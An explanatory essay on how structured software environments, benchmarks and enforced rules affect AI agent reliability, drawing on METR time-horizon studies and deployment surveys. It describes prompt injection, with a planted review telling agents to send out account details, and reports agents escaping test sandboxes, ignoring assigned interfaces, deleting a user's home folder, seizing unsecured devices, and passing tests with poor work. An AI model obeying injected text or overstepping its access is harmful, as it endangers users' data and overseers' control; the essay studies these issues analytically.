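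In 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he also argued that failures in serious software can do great harm, as they can in self-driving, and that this is what made self-driving slow to develop. One bug could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and said a coding agent with a comparable record would make its first mistake much sooner because it produces code constantly.

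A few months later, in February 2026, Karpathy was far more positive, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On the podcast No Priors, he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December, although agents still sometimes gave him something completely wrong.

Terminals, APIs and automated tests existed long before December 2025, so a structured environment alone was evidently not enough to make agents work. Karpathy credited the models, which he said had crossed a threshold of coherence, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

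But structure probably helped produce those better models. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Karpathy told the No Priors podcast that laboratories can improve a model in any area where results are easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests. He sees much less progress in areas that are harder to score, and complained that models still tell the same joke they told three or four years ago.

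Software may therefore help agents by letting developers give a model a huge amount of cheap practice, which a robot can get only in simulation. This benefit has little to do with excluding rare situations. It is largest for tasks that a program can grade, and it may not carry over to other tasks.

### Six kinds of structure

The table compares four settings where an agent might work, using six separate properties. A code repository holds a program's files and a record of past changes. The website is an ordinary live site that the agent operates by looking at the page and clicking.

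| Property | API | Sandbox | Code repository | Graphical website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set of typed actions | Yes | No, a shell inside it accepts almost anything | No, the agent can write any text | Partly, through buttons and forms |
| Readable state | Only what the commands return | Yes, for files and programs inside | Yes, for the code | Only what the page shows |
| Repeatable results | Depends on the service behind it | Mostly, if it has no outside connection | Mostly | Seldom, since pages change |
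| Reset and copying | Only if the provider offers it | Usually | Yes, for recorded files | No |
| Automatic checks | Of the form of a command | Only if someone adds them | Often, if it has tests | Of some form entries |
| Containment | Partly, through permissions | Yes, if it works as intended | No | No |

The most important difference, between the first two columns, is that an API limits how an agent acts, while a sandbox limits where its effects go. An agent whose only command pays an invoice can't delete a folder by accident, but if it pays the wrong supplier, the money has left the company. An agent with an unrestricted command line inside a sandbox with no network connection can delete every file in there, but its developers can restore a copy in a few minutes.

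An API also limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to act. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small job on the code-hosting site GitHub. Some runs offered typed commands, and others a command line, where an agent writes text commands as a programmer would. Agents often ignored their assigned interface. To keep them on the typed commands, the researchers removed the login details the command line needed, so that any attempt to use it would fail visibly.

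A finite set of typed commands rules out malformed actions but not wrong ones. For example, a command to book a room accepts any correctly formatted date, even if it is the wrong one. The set may also be too small for the job. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) points out that websites offer a far narrower range of actions through their APIs than through their pages. Graphical interfaces let an agent do nearly everything a person can do, but the agent has to find each control by sight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which graphical interfaces "expand reach by weakening structure".

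An agent can read the state of software directly instead of estimating it, much as Kiva's robots read codes on the floor. For example, it can look up whether a file contains a certain line. But an API reveals only what its commands return. In one of the GitHub runs, a configuration mistake made the site refuse every typed command, yet the result looked like an ordinary partial success. Only the agent's closing message revealed the cause. State is even harder to read from a screen, where a screenshot taken just after a click may show the page before it has changed.

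Software also behaves more consistently than physical objects. Running the same test on the same files normally gives the same result, whereas a soft bag seldom lies in the same shape twice. The model is often less consistent than the software it works in, since it can take different actions from the same starting point.

Resetting is routine in a sandbox, but returning to the middle of a task takes more work. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) ran a code editor in a container, a sandbox with its own files and processes, and added a way to save its state partway through a task. An agent can then try one approach, go back and try another. In their own comparison, none of 11 other test environments could save state this way, although nine could score an agent's work automatically by running code.

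Resetting and checking are most valuable together, because the agent can then retry the jobs it gets wrong. Suppose it gets a job right 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. With a perfect check and three attempts, it gets 97% of jobs right. But if the check passes one wrong result in ten, about 4% of the accepted results will be wrong, even with unlimited attempts.

Checks can also reject good work. The tests in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of long programming tasks, require particular names and behaviour, so they may fail a correct solution written another way. People therefore added written requirements and interface details to each task. Without these additions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower. Alier Forment and colleagues found a simpler fault in their own checks. One condition specified an issue number, but each reset assigned a new number, so no agent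 could satisfy it.

Containment is often missing because many people run agents on their own computers. Willison (2026) also quotes a description of a bug in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from July 2026. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining where the user's home folder was, and mistakenly deleted the real home folder.

Giving an agent an API can remove a safeguard. *Build the web for agents* warns that an agent with a powerful API key can bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that a person would meet on the website. Karpathy said on the No Priors podcast that his home agent had found his loudspeakers on the network, saw that they had no password and worked out how to control them. He hadn't yet given it access to his email or calendar, partly for security reasons. A sandbox is a stronger barrier, but in 2026 AI agents got out of several test environments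 that their developers had meant to contain them.

### Changing the interface and keeping the model

If structured interfaces make agents more dependable, the same model should do better with a more structured one. Early experiments supported this. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, which had the model GPT-4 Turbo repair reported faults in real programs. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes SWE-agent's commands for searching, viewing and editing files and for running tests. On a set of 300 faults, the model repaired 18% with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

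*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared APIs with web browsing on WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of several kinds of website. The browsing agent read a text outline of each page and clicked on its elements, while the API agent wrote short programs that called the sites' APIs. A third agent could do both.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Browsing only | 14.8% |
| API only | 29.2% |
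| Both | 38.9% |

One task was to count a particular user's changes to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list and kept scrolling past other people's changes. It used up its 15 steps and answered zero. The API agent downloaded the list and counted the matching names in three lines of code.

The sites' APIs were incomplete by default. The copy of the code-hosting site GitLab had 988 well-documented commands, but the discussion site had 31 and no documentation. Song and colleagues had to write some of the discussion site's commands and used a language model to write the documentation. The shopping site's API had no way to add an item to a wish list. The agent that could use both the APIs and the websites probably did best because it could turn to the website when the API lacked a command it needed.

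The advantage of structured interfaces is much less consistent in newer models. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, such as renaming audio tracks or editing slides. Some agents used the screen, mouse and keyboard, while others used a published set of commands for each application. All agents got the same instructions and starting files, and the same program checked their results.

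This time the agents did much better with the screen than with the commands. GPT-5.4 completed 59% of the tasks with the screen and 24% with the commands, and two Claude models did 24 and 32 percentage points worse with the commands. The more advanced GPT-5.5 reached 48% with the commands, still below GPT-5.4 with the screen.

The main problem was the commands, which covered only 38% of the conditions that the checks required. Of the 80 failed command-line attempts that the researchers examined, 75 failed because commands were missing or didn't work as documented. Agents using the screen failed for other reasons, such as doing steps in the wrong order or not finding the right control. When the researchers added the missing commands, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48% to 69%. The 69% is an upper bound because they used the checking program to see what was missing.

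The rules also barred the command-line agents from writing their own programs or editing files directly, both of which coding agents normally do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an incomplete set of commands can be worse than a screen, but weaker evidence about command lines in general.

The gap between using a screen and using text commands nearly disappears when both offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, built software for four tasks, including finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in videos. They gave Google's Gemini Flash models either a screen or text commands for the same operations. The scores differed by at most four points, and were higher with the screen in two of the four tasks. However, the researchers designed the screens for the experiment, so the agents didn't have to deal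 with the clutter of ordinary websites.

Models have also become much better at using screens. When the first version of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, appeared in 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86% of a revised version using the screen alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). This skill makes up for some of the structure that screens lack, just as newer cameras let Amazon's robots recognise people, whom Kiva's fences kept out.

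Access to both interfaces still helps. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that adding typed tools to screen-based agents raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. The gain over the better single interface was only about three percentage points on that benchmark, but about 32 points on *WeaveBench* (2026), whose long tasks require both interfaces. On *WeaveBench*, agents with only a screen completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and agents with only a command line completed at most 3.5%.

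Two comparisons of typed commands with command lines suggest that neither is reliably better. Both comparisons used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer typed commands to agents. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared two interfaces that offered exactly the same actions. In a simulated household described in text, a small model, Qwen3-14B, scored 20% with typed commands and 57% with a command line. In a simulated shop, it scored 64% with typed commands and 60% with a command line. Most of the six models tested were small or old, so the choice of interface may matter less for the best current models.

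In the GitHub experiment, failures were about equally common with both interfaces. The scaffolding, the program that passes requests between the model and its tools, mattered more, at least for cost. The two simplest scaffoldings offered only a command line. The other five cost 5 to 28 times as much to run, even when they also used a command line. That result comes from a single task with six operations, which every model could complete in at least some runs.

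These experiments measure how interfaces affect average performance, not how often rare failures occur. An interface could raise the average without removing those failures. A success rate of 86% is less than one nine (90%), and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on OSWorld's original 369 tasks would show only that an agent fails less than about once in 120 tasks.

### Tools that are hard to misuse

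Developers can change the interfaces that agents use. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* (2024) recommends applying poka-yoke to an agent's tools, so that mistakes become harder to make. For example, Anthropic's coding agent made mistakes with relative file addresses, which depend on the folder the agent is working in, after it had moved to another folder. The developers changed the tool to require complete addresses, which removed the wrong option, as the cut corner of a SIM card does. The model then used the tool without error, and nobody had to teach it to be more careful.

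SWE-agent's file editor had a similar safeguard, which rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error and showed the model the reason. Without this check, the agent repaired 15% of faults instead of 18%. The difference is only nine faults out of 300, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The check can't catch a formula that is syntactically valid but wrong.

The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a general-purpose command line. This suggests that newer models no longer need the special commands. Tools that compensate for a model's weakness may become unnecessary as models improve, but a tool that prevents a serious mistake can remain useful even if the mistake is rare.

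In another approach, Shi and colleagues had a model first choose an action, such as opening a particular drawer, and then write the command for it. If the command failed because of how the model had written it, the model could rewrite the command but not choose a different action. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in all six settings they tried, by up to nine points.

Software can now develop some of these tools itself. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) started with a basic set of operations for desktop programs and improved it automatically. A small open model completed 22 of 92 new tasks with the improved set, compared with 15 without either set. Other models could use the operations too. For scientific software, however, the developers repeated the whole process from the basic set, much as a factory needs a new fixture when the product changes.

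## Where software environments are as open as the physical world

Typed commands, resettable folders and automatic tests exist only where somebody has provided them, and much of the work people want to give an agent is done in places that lack them.

In the first, an agent has to repair a program that prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent can read every file in the repository, and a test reproduces the fault. It can try a repair, run the tests, discard its changes and start again as often as needed. If the tests are good, the job is finished when they pass.

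In the second case, a customer wants a refund for a damaged lamp from a shop the agent has never dealt with. The agent has to find the returns policy, work out whether the lamp qualifies and fill in a form that it should submit only once. Someone at the shop may then ask for a photograph or offer a voucher, and no test can determine whether the voucher is good enough.

Both jobs happen entirely in software, but the refund takes place in an open world. Websites change, other people and programs react, some content is hostile, and there is no agreed test of success.

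### Pages that change, and copies that don't

The shop may have moved its returns form last week or replaced it with a chat window. An agent that follows a recorded series of clicks will fail, while one that looks at each page afresh will often cope. Such changes are rare on any one site, but an agent that uses 20 websites, each of which changes something important about once a month, will encounter nearly five changes a week.

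Pages can also change while the agent is working. A login may expire, the last replacement lamp may sell out, or the site may show a different layout to half its visitors.

Testers often avoid this by building copies of websites, such as the WebArena copies on which Song and colleagues compared browsing with APIs. A copy stays the same between runs, and testers can reset it and check the result with a program. The invoice job is easy for the same reasons, so a high score on copied websites is weak evidence that an agent will do well on live ones.

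Comparing published scores for the two kinds of site doesn't measure the effect of openness either, because the tasks usually differ too. Repeatedly testing a purchase on a live site would mean buying the same item many times, so testers have a reason to prefer tasks that only look something up, which may be easier. Live sites may also block automated visitors, so an agent can fail because of an access rule rather than because it misunderstood the page.

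In a fair test, testers would copy a site and give the same agent the same tasks on the copy and the original on the same day. If the agent completed 80% of the tasks on the copy and 65% on the original, the 15-point difference would come from using the live site. Testers would still have to count blocked visits separately.

### Other people and programs

A form has a fixed set of fields, but the person who reads it can reply in any way. The shop's clerk might ask when the damage happened, point to an exception in the policy or offer half the price. If each side writes five messages and the clerk has only four plausible replies each time, there are 1,024 possible conversations. The agent's messages also affect the replies. If the agent mentions in its first message that the customer would accept a voucher, the clerk will probably offer one.

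Robot builders have the same trouble with people, as Fetch Robotics found with its warehouse pickers. A shop can remove some of this variety by offering an API for returns with a short list of possible answers. But the shop has to build the API, and difficult cases will probably still go to a clerk.

### Content written to mislead an agent

A search for the shop's returns page might lead to a fraudster's imitation of it. Or a product review might contain instructions for AI agents to send the customer's account details somewhere. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the web page as text, so it can mistake instructions on the page for its user's. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

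Typed commands give little protection. A command that fetches reviews can guarantee that each review has text, a date and a star rating, but not that the text is honest. A coding agent is also exposed if it reads bug reports from strangers or downloads other people's code.

Hostile content also violates an assumption behind the earlier arithmetic, that how often a situation occurs doesn't depend on how well the machine handles it. Attackers look for whatever an agent handles badly and then produce more of it, whereas snow doesn't become more frequent because a car handles it badly. Suppose an agent fails half the time on a kind of text that appears on one page in a million, so it fails on one page in two million. If attackers discover the weakness and put such text on one page in a thousand, the agent fails on one page in 2,000.

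A long, successful test is therefore less reassuring, because the test pages date from before anyone found the weakness. The damage can also spread quickly because many customers' agents run the same model. A trick that works on one may work on the others, much as several Waymo cars misread the same kind of construction zone.

### Goals without an agreed test

Suppose the shop offers £35 in cash or a £45 voucher. Some customers would prefer the voucher, and others never want to shop there again. The customer may not have thought about which they prefer before the offer arrived. An agent can ask, but if it asks about everything, it saves the customer little work.

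The invoice repair avoids this because somebody has already turned the goal into tests, but those tests may be incomplete. A repair could pass them and still leave code that the next programmer can't follow, so even a repository is only partly closed in this respect.

### METR's messiness scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how far such features hold agents back. Its analysis first appeared in March 2025, and METR later added models such as OpenAI's o3. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The formula is

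p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%. The horizon of o3 was about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

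The tasks resembled the invoice repair much more than the refund. A program scored every task. None involved other autonomous agents, few penalized a single mistake, and the surroundings seldom changed unless the agent changed them. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated the longer tasks, about 100 of them, on 16 factors that they expected to make real work harder. A task's messiness score is the number of these factors it has.

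| Kind of difficulty | Factors |
|---|---|
| Changing surroundings | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| Others who act | The agent must coordinate with others, or manage several processes, in real time |
| Opponents | Another agent or program exploits weak behaviour |
| Unclear success | Scoring is not purely automatic; a useful result must meet unstated requirements; the scoring rules leave the best course uncertain; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
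| Costly mistakes | A limited resource can run out; the starting state is hard to restore; an ordinary mistake can permanently lower the score |
| Other features | The task comes from real life; it has an unusual constraint; the agent must seek out information; it must modify itself or build a tool; it must improve its own general abilities |

In this grouping, which is not METR's, only the eight factors in the first four rows correspond to the four kinds of openness. The score therefore measures openness only roughly, because it also counts other things that make work hard.

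The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On a rough count, the refund would score about 10, because it comes from real life, happens on a changing site, requires finding information and coordinating with others in real time, is hard to undo, and has no clear measure of success.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8.1%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. If that trend held, going from a score of 2 to a score of 10 would lower the success rate by about 65%. But none of METR's tasks scored above 8, so these data can't show whether the trend continues that far.

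On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is evidence against the idea that agents were improving only in tidy environments, but they still succeeded less often on the messier tasks.

### Why messiness is hard to separate from difficulty

Kwa and colleagues warn that their factors are somewhat biased against the models of the time, because they picked features they already expected to cause trouble. The relationship may therefore look stronger than it should, and it may hold less well for much older or newer models.

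Messier tasks also tend to take longer, and the set contained very few that were both short and messy, so any error in the predicted effect of length could look like an effect of messiness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and its results give a reason to worry about such an error. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length adds almost no difficulty for the models, but above 30 minutes it adds a good deal. Going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The messiness result might survive a correction for this, but its size could change.

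An experiment avoids the problem by changing only one METR task, in which an agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a document. The researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed the document's name from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the model o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%.

This happened because the original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the document was named "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. There were only about a hundred runs, so if METR split them evenly between the two versions, a difference of this size could be due to chance. Even so, a small error in tidy instructions can hurt an agent, and mess that slows people down won't necessarily make it do worse.

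METR's other small study used real work from one of its own repositories. The staff who maintained the code judged the results as they would a colleague's. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. None of about 30 attempts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded. A maintainer did the job in less than five minutes, while an outside contractor needed 93. Across the jobs that both groups tried, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

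The contractors often didn't know the tools. The models did, but they struggled with the wider context of the code. Some of that context is what maintainers have learned from earlier faults and their employer's priorities. An agent can read every file in a repository, but it won't find what the maintainers never wrote down. These models are now old, and the study covered only a handful of jobs, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between insiders and outsiders should have changed less, because both groups are people.

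### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR has since found more direct evidence that automatic tests overstate what agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on a program's score. This is better evidence than the messiness scores because changing the scoring doesn't make the task harder to attempt. The agents were producing work that passed the tests but fell short of what a person would want.

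The same page shows that success depends largely on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps much less than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance on each attempt at a task in the mixed group. With a perfect check and three attempts, it would complete about 63% of all the tasks, compared with 88% if it had a 50% chance on each attempt at every task.

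An average can therefore hide kinds of task on which an agent nearly always fails, and finding these takes a wide range of tests. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. If the tasks are too similar or unrealistic, they may leave out a kind on which the agent would fail in actual use. METR also noted that all its tasks were self-contained, while most jobs that take people months require collaboration.

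In November 2026, METR published results for a wider set of tasks, some much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

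METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best design work improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5, by METR's grading.

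The results don't isolate the effect of having no agreed test, because designing a useful evaluation is difficult for people too and may be harder than most of the programming tasks. Faisal adds that METR had only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This makes it hard to say how quickly models are improving at this kind of work.

Errors in the human times probably matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for uncertain times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR introduced a bias by assigning stronger people to harder tasks.

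### What the models have practised

Models may also do worse on judgment because they have practised it less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately worked on both subjects, and both have easily checked answers, which Karpathy considers very useful in training. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that this setup has received less attention in training, but the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

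The two explanations overlap, since the lack of an agreed test is one reason laboratories can't easily provide the practice. They still lead to different expectations. If agents mainly lack practice, a good way of grading judgment during training could improve them everywhere, without anyone rearranging the websites and offices where they work. If the problem is that the customer hasn't decided between cash and a voucher, a better-trained agent can guess more sensibly, but it still has to guess or ask.

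Hostile content is different again. Practice can teach a model to ignore known tricks, but attackers can respond with new ones.

### Delegated work inside AI companies

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which includes data on its own researchers' use of coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

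The agents did far better at watching training runs than at rewriting complicated software. Openness alone would be a poor predictor of this result, because a training run changes while the agent watches it, whereas code stays still and usually comes with tests. Watching for trouble is presumably the easier task, and that seems to have mattered more than the difference in environment.

The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that real work is much messier than the tests suggest. He estimates from company data that agents' success falls below 80% once tasks take longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Using a general index of benchmark scores, he estimates that METR's method would give roughly nine hours and six hours for the same models, which is 33 and 41 times higher.

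ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is far too small to close such a gap. Impossible requests might explain more of it, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. METR similarly warns that if 2% of the tasks in its own tests are faulty, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

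Another part of the gap may depend on whose time the companies counted. METR's times come largely from contractors who are new to the work. If the companies' times are for experienced staff, and these staff are 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, as in METR's own repository, the gap shrinks from 33 or 41 times to between about 2 and 8 times. That correction is probably too large, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, which reduces insiders' advantage.

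If that explanation is even partly right, agents struggle with real work partly because they lack knowledge about the company and its code. Staff could write more of this knowledge down, which would be another way to structure the environment and would also help new employees.

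## Restricting tools and tasks for AI agents on purpose

Many companies that deploy AI agents add a good deal of structure beyond what software provides by default, which suggests that the default isn't enough.

### What companies restrict

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in service or in a pilot, and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were also in service or in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a predefined workflow, in which the developers fix the order of the tasks. For example, one agent that seeks insurance approval for medical treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent chooses how to do each task, but not the order. Only one team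 let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

In the survey, 68% of the 60 respondents to the question said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. This may be because the chance of an error grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the other steps, completes ten steps without an error in about 82% of runs, but 100 steps in only 13%. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds on it.

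The teams also limited agents' access to systems. One agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems itself. Other agents have the same access rights as the person using them, or work through a simplified API that hides the real system.

These results are good evidence that ordinary software wasn't structured enough for these teams, but weaker evidence that the restrictions made the agents reliable, because the study has no comparison group of failed projects. The researchers also found many participants through their own professional networks and finished collecting data in November 2025, just before the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed that December.

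### Longer runs, with people still checking

Newer surveys cover different groups, so they can't show a trend, but people are still checking much of the work. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies' use of agents from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. All of them could get capable agents, and companies at different levels differed mainly in how well they could limit the information an agent saw and check what it produced.

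*Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Of the 159 who used language models, 86.8% had to intervene to some degree. Among the 60 users who mostly gave the model a whole goal to pursue, 46 had to intervene.

Managers report more independence for agents. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) describes a survey of 200 senior leaders for Caylent, a company that sells cloud services. All of them were already exploring agents, and 59.5% said they ran agents autonomously in production. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2026), 98% of the same leaders would let agents change live systems on their own under specific conditions. So a company can give an agent more independence and more rules at the same time. However, the consultancy Deloitte found that about 80%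 of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature controls, such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone.

Usage records are probably better evidence than managers' answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or its user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the top one in 1,000) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. On the company's API, about 80% of agents' actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Claude classified these actions, but it couldn't see safeguards outside the recorded exchange.

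### An operational design domain for a refund agent

One way to write down such limits is to borrow the ODD from self-driving. Khlaaf (2023) proposed this for AI systems in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. A general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks across all of them, so Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

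Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories:

- the application, such as law or human health
- the users and agents, who include customers, the people whose data trained the system, and anyone expected to catch its mistakes
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as its training data or its interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race, disability and language
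- assets that could suffer, such as money, data and staff

Assessors list what could go wrong in combinations of these. They then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards and rate it again. This is a sensible way to think of problems before deployment, but Khlaaf doesn't test whether assessors find more hazards this way or settle how to estimate a hazard's likelihood.

A deployed agent also needs limits that can be checked while it works. The table gives an ODD for an imaginary agent that handles refunds for the lamp shop.

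| Attribute | Condition | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Refunds on goods bought from the shop in the past 60 days | Ordinary code |
| Users | The logged-in customer who placed the order | Ordinary code |
| Tools | Look up an order, read the returns policy, refund the original card, pass the case to staff | Ordinary code |
| Data | That customer's orders and messages | Ordinary code |
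| Amounts | Up to £50 per order and £100 per customer per month | Ordinary code |
| Fairness | Similar refusal rates for customers who write fluent and less fluent English | Staff, from a sample of past cases |
| Hand over to staff | The amount is over a limit, or the payment provider hasn't confirmed the refund | Ordinary code |
| Hand over to staff | The customer mentions an injury, seems to be committing fraud or asks about something other than refunds | A language model, or staff |

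The monthly limit stops a customer from making five £40 claims on separate orders, each within the first limit.

The shop can also choose what happens to the agent's output. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) sorts public templates for automated work into three designs: the model's output triggers an action directly, a person approves it first, or the model only drafts or summarises text. A cautious shop might start by using the agent only for drafts.

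### Where the boundary is hard to find

The last row causes most of the trouble. A customer who writes "it gave my son a shock" is reporting an injury, but a search for the word "hurt" would miss this message and flag one that says "it wouldn't hurt to ask". A second language model would do better, but it would also make mistakes, some of which might be the same as the agent's. The shuttle in the business park can measure rain in millimetres and look up its position on a map, but there is no comparable way to check what people type.

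Companies seem to find it hard to define when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 45% of respondents cited this difficulty.

The refund agent can also leave its domain without using a tool. Suppose a customer asks whether the guarantee still covers a lamp after rewiring, and the agent confidently says yes. The checks on its commands can't stop this answer, because it involves no command. The shop may still have to honour it. In 2024 Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

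A general-purpose agent is harder to confine because nobody has fixed its job in advance. If it has an unrestricted command line, the "tools" row of its ODD has a single entry that permits almost anything. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agents' safety and security. Five of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents stated general rules that someone could verify from a record of the agent's actions, while none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

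### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for three specialised agents: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. For 88 of those rules, a simple check was enough, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on a ticket before cancelling it.

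The other rules concerned tone, made-up information, the order of questions, and judgment. One airline rule says not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and code can't reliably determine whether a customer has asked. The airline could instead block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". Code could enforce that rule, but it would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

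The researchers also measured the effect of such checks. Every agent had the full rules in its instructions. In one condition, code also blocked any command that broke a checkable rule and told the agent why.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a checkable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
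| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations fell to zero by design, because the same code blocked and counted them. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, which is the more informative result. The airline gains could be due to chance, as there were only 50 tasks, but the gains in the last two rows are statistically significant. A likely reason for the gains is that an agent that learns why a command failed can try a permitted one instead.

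Instructions alone worked much worse when users wanted the agent to misbehave. Without checks, the medical assistant broke a rule in 62% of runs in which simulated users tried to talk it into doing so. The experiment is limited because a language model wrote most of the medical rules and nobody measured how often the agents broke the rules that code can't enforce. Still, it shows that stating a rule clearly to a model is much less reliable than enforcing it with a few lines of code.

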